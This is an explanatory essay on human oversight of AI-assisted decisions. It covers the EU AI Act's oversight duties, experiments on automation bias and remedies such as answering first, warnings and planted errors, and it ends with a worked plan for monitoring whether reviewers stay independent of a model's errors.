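The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

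- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Member states can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, seeing the system's proposed match may mislead both people in the same way.

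Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties. Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Automation bias depends on both the provider and the organisation using the system. The provider designs the screen that the parking officer sees, and the council decides how much time she has for each case.

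None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is sensible, but awareness alone may not achieve much. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments all knew the model made mistakes, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer should catch. A council could train its officer, give her a stop button and warn her about automation bias without finding out whether she notices wrongful refusals.

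### Is it worth having an overseer who misses errors?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. He wrote that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the rules expect, and that the rules give governments an excuse to use flawed systems, because officials can say that a person has the final word. In the parking example, the council could assure the woman that an officer had reviewed her case, although the officer was unlikely to spot the mistake. If the case became a scandal, the officer might get the blame.

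Green proposes putting more of the burden on institutions. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the decision. For the council, this would mean testing the officer on cases with known errors before relying on her.

One reply is that the authority to stop a system is valuable even when overseers are bad at judging single cases. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 people a week and the officer notices only 5 of these mistakes. The other 95 go uncorrected, but five similar mistakes in a week may make her suspect a fault and stop the system. Appeals, complaints and audits can also reveal that a system is failing, but they protect people only if someone has the power to act on them.

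The reply is weaker when overseers share the model's errors. If the officer has come to believe, like the model, that people who can walk on some days don't qualify, she won't notice any of these wrong refusals, even at 5 a week. The council then depends on complaints from people who may not know that the decision was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in AI safety research there may be no such later chance to catch an error, because the first sign of a wrong assessment could be harm done by a model already in use.

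Stopping a system also interrupts the work it does. Once the council has moved the staff who used to handle permits to other jobs, the officer can't stop the system without leaving thousands of applicants waiting. Her authority to stop it is more useful if the council keeps another way to process applications.

Green's criticism and this reply are largely compatible. Councils should have someone who can stop a failing system, but having such a person doesn't give the woman with the fluctuating illness a reason to trust the officer's signature on her refusal.

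## Which practices keep human judgment independent?

People can become less likely to follow a model's errors if they answer before seeing its advice or are told how often it is wrong. Both practices take little effort, but in the trials that included people working alone, neither raised accuracy on the cases the model got wrong to the level of those people. Having people judge some cases without the model protects independence more reliably. This takes more effort, but an organisation also needs those cases to find out whether its reviewers are still independent.

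A good practice would lead people to reject more of a model's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. It would also protect the judgments they make later without the model. Few trials have measured all three outcomes, and most leave out the later judgments.

### Answering before seeing the model

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's findings. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise it.

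Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings rarely changed it when the AI disagreed, so they followed fewer of its errors but also used less of its good advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its findings straight away helped only marginally, because the radiologists who did so also followed its mistakes. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

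Answering first took no extra time, but when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. This is a drawback because disagreement is most useful when it leads to another check. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had few participants and used deliberately difficult images.

Other results conflict. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier study in which answering before seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy slightly and another in which it made no difference. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's ended up agreeing with it more than physicians who worked with it throughout. According to the paper, they adopted its correct suggestions or found their own correct diagnosis confirmed, so their greater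 agreement is not evidence that they shared more of its errors.

In the 2023 tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute, practice on earlier cases did not protect people from repeating the AI's errors, so it cannot replace answering each case before seeing the AI's answer.

### What a recorded first answer reveals

When a reviewer and a model give the same final answer, nobody can tell whether she agreed with it or copied it. If the software locks in her first answer before showing her the model's, the organisation can compare her errors with the model's, case by case, once it knows the right answers. It can also count how many errors the advice corrected and how many it introduced. Suppose she switches to the model's answer on 130 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right on 100 of them. The advice corrected 100 of her errors and introduced 30 new ones, but her final accuracy would show only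 the net gain of 70 right answers.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice protects it from the advice on that case, but not from what they have learned from earlier advice. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's first answers drifted towards the network's bias. People who know advice is coming may also put less effort into their first answer, or try to guess what the model will say. An organisation therefore still needs some cases where no advice follows the person's answer.

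### Making people slow down

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms, using results from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

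| Share who picked the right ingredient | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the right answers that people lost when the AI gave wrong advice, but it made almost no difference to accuracy over all questions. The averages imply that people with forcing did about five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. Even if accuracy stays the same, oversight improves when people repeat fewer of the AI's errors, provided someone acts on the cases where they disagree with the AI.

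The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who liked or trusted a system tended to do worse with it, so a company that installs the design its staff prefer may be choosing the one that misleads them most. The experiment did not test whether forcing protected people's judgment when they later worked without the AI.

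Newer trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who only identified assumptions missed fewer errors than those who only considered changes, but not significantly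 fewer than those who did neither.

The trial's two analyses also give conflicting results. In the raw averages, people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate group. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, their odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of people with no prompt. This reversal makes the trial a poor basis for adding the step to everyone's work.

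### Warnings about the model's errors

One easy practice is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue task, in which a fictitious AI always mislabels one kind of sample. In the first, they told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the other two, they warned people only in general terms that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people were wrong about the samples that the AI mislabelled.

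| Experiment and message | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

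In the first experiment, students who were told that 20% of the advice was wrong made significantly fewer errors than those who were given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. Once everyone worked alone, the three groups did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, people who were warned did better across the two phases combined, with no sign that the benefit shrank once the AI was gone.

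In the third experiment, the warning hardly helped while people were using the AI. Afterwards, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, but warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the errors people carried over. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between the unwarned and warned groups (15% and 6%) was not significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, although it was before the correction.

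In all three experiments, however, people who had heard about errors made fewer of them once they worked alone, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. A rough pooling of the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 17. Warnings therefore probably protect later judgments somewhat, at least for the few minutes these experiments covered.

People who were warned did about as well as the others on samples the AI labelled correctly, so being more careful didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy there. But the task was so easy that they barely needed the AI's advice. In a task where people depend on the AI, a warning might make them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

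Knowing how often a model is wrong also doesn't tell people which cases it gets wrong. The students who heard no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its mistakes more than the others did. A warning that describes those cases, such as "this model often misjudges samples near the boundary", should be more useful, but these experiments did not test one. People also can't always act on a warning. Those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their opinions just as much when they knew about the bias.

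### Explanations that people can check

On average, explaining an AI's advice has not helped people notice bad reasoning, though many systems give explanations for that purpose. Vicente and Matute note that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In some other studies, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the participants who correctly answered only 8% of the questions the AI got wrong were shown an explanation each time.

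A fluent explanation can make an answer seem more reliable without making it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Anyone can check a model's claim that a contract expires in March by reading the clause it quotes. But to check a claim that a lump is harmless because its edge is smooth, a radiologist has to read the scan again. Machine-checked proofs reduce the effort of checking the most, since a program does it.

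### Deciding who sees the model

People can't follow a model's answer if they haven't seen it. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, the AI acted as a separate third reader. This keeps the radiologists' first opinions independent of the AI. They can still benefit from its good advice in the group discussion that follows, as long as that discussion usually reaches the right answer.

The organisation has to pay for a full human reading and for someone to settle disagreements, which are more frequent when readers are independent. A reader also stays independent only if she rarely sees the model's output elsewhere. A nurse practitioner in Toronto who often saw a model's assessments began to anticipate them.

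Another option is to divide the cases between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. Many also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

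In the first stage, with 1,501 people, participants did worse than they would have done by copying the AI whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They gave its confident estimates too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. But on statements with even odds, where copying the AI would be no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. A second stage compared several ways of dividing the work:

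| Cases where the AI is confident | Cases where it is uncertain | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | People alone | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI alone | People alone | 74.7% |
| AI alone | People with the AI's estimate | 74.9% |

The last two rows matter most for independence. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. People can therefore judge those cases without seeing the AI's estimates, with almost no loss of accuracy.

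The drawback is that nobody checks the confident cases. If the AI is 95% sure of each of 10,000 answers and its confidence is accurate, 500 of them are wrong, and all 500 go through unchecked. That may be acceptable for trivia but not for missed tumours, so an organisation would need to audit a random sample of what it automates. It would also need many cases with known answers to calibrate the AI. Its staff would get no practice on ordinary cases.

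The gain in accuracy may not last either. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still give some statements to people but would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. Accuracy on this task is therefore becoming a weaker reason to keep people involved. The stronger reason is that some errors are serious enough to justify a separate check.

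### Unaided work and planted errors

Organisations can also schedule regular work without the model to keep people's skills in use. The evidence that this works is thin, and the colonoscopy studies, which come closest to testing it, point in different directions. (For trainees, assistants that give hints instead of answers may be a better safeguard.)

Patients or customers lose the model's help on unaided cases unless the model can check those cases afterwards. For example, a radiologist could record her conclusion about a scan, and a colleague could then compare it with the AI's. This isn't possible in a colonoscopy, because the examination is over by the time anyone could make the comparison.

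Planting errors is a way to test people while they work with the model. Airports use a version of this, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag and soon notifies the screener that it was a test. A company could likewise replace a few of a model's right answers with wrong ones and record which errors its reviewers catch.

Because the company already knows the right answers, it can learn a lot from a few cases and tell reviewers immediately how they did. There is indirect evidence that this would help. Shaw and Nave's participants judged a chatbot's advice better when they received both payment and feedback.

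The planted errors have to resemble the model's own. Most people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught simple slips but missed figures that broke the rules, so a reviewer who catches planted slips may still miss more important errors. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more suspicious of the model than its real errors alone would. Someone has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

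### Asking several models

Showing people advice from several models might keep them from repeating one model's mistakes, since another model might contradict it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions. Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

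With three advisers, people were more accurate than with one at predicting income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and second dates (medians of 68% and 64%), but not significantly so at predicting reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task. Unanimity had a strong influence, as the results for three advisers show:

| Prediction | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissenter | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / one dissenter |
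|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Second date | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct first answer but much less likely to accept a correction. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because the experiment did not assign agreement at random and advisers tend to agree on easier questions. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's first answers on any of the three tasks, and people's confidence fell on two of them. The experiment did not test what people did later without advice.

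Disagreement is also a poor guide to whether a panel is reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent advisers would visibly disagree, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but a user would see such a split in about 61% of cases and might distrust an answer that is almost certainly right. A close vote can still justify less trust. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. These results are purely mathematical, and nobody has yet tested how people respond to such panels.

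Too little disagreement among AI models can be a sign that they share errors. Three independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be unanimous on 73% of cases and all wrong on one case in 1,000. If a company finds its three models unanimous far more often than that, either many of its cases are easy or the models share errors. The second explanation is a serious possibility with language models, which often share errors. Tsuchiya and Baba chose advisers whose predictions varied. A panel of similar chatbots would include fewer dissenters, and people would be under the most pressure to conform when all the models were wrong.

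### A monitoring plan for one team

Researchers rarely check how people change as they use a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with the effects of repeated use. An organisation that wants to know whether its own staff still judge independently will have to measure that itself.

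Suppose ten people at a food company check whether packaging lists every allergen in a recipe. Together they check 20,000 labels every six months. A model suggests "pass" or "fail" for each label and is wrong about 5% of the time. For one label in 20, picked at random, the software stores the suggestion but never shows it to the reviewer. This gives 1,000 unaided judgments, 100 from each person.

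Two specialists who don't use the model then work out the right answer for all 1,000 labels, without seeing the reviewer's or the model's answers. Checking only the disagreements would save time but miss every shared error, because the reviewer and the model agreed on those labels.

The company also needs a baseline from before the team had the model. This sample should be larger, because a mistake in the baseline would distort every later comparison. With 4,000 labels, the model would be wrong on about 200. The table shows invented results, with the baseline scaled to 1,000 labels.

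| Unaided judgments on 1,000 labels | Before the model | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, reviewer right | 855 | 857 |
| Model right, reviewer wrong | 95 | 93 |
| Model wrong, reviewer right | 40 | 32 |
| Model wrong, reviewer wrong | 10 | 18 |

The team's accuracy has hardly changed (from 89.5% to 88.9%), but the team now misses 18 of the model's 50 errors, up from 10. The correlation between the team's errors and the model's has risen from 0.07 to 0.18. If the team had simply lost skill, or the recipes had become harder, it should also have made more errors where the model was right, but it didn't.

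The team could miss more of the model's errors in one check by chance, so the company might decide in advance to act if the team misses 16 or more of the 50. Under a binomial distribution, a team that still truly misses 20% of the errors would reach that threshold in about 3% of checks, and a team that now misses 40% would reach it in about 90%. The rule would detect a rise to 30% only 43% of the time. If the true rate stays at 20%, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks is about 27%, so the company should first respond to an alarm by repeating the test on fresh labels.

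If the second sample confirms the result, the company can sort the missed errors by kind. Suppose most of them involve tahini, which the model doesn't recognise as sesame. The company can send every recipe with tahini to someone who doesn't use the model, tell the whole team about the fault, and plant a few labels with this error in their work. If the misses have no pattern, the company would do better to give the team more unaided work with feedback.

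A comparison over time still can't prove that the model caused the change. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly staggering when people start and stop using a system, and keeping some people who always use it and some who never do. Researchers can then compare people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. Each group would need to see about 82 of the model's errors, or about 1,640 labels, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between missing 20% and missing 40% of those errors. A team of ten would have to combine its results with other teams' or collect them for longer. It also can't use the six-monthly samples to judge individuals, since each person sees only about five of the model's errors.

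The main expense is the specialists' time. At five minutes a label each, they would need about 170 hours every six months. They would need more hours as the model improves, because the test depends on its errors. If the model were wrong on only 1% of labels, the company would need 5,000 unaided judgments to see 50 errors. It might then have to rely mostly on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the model's own.
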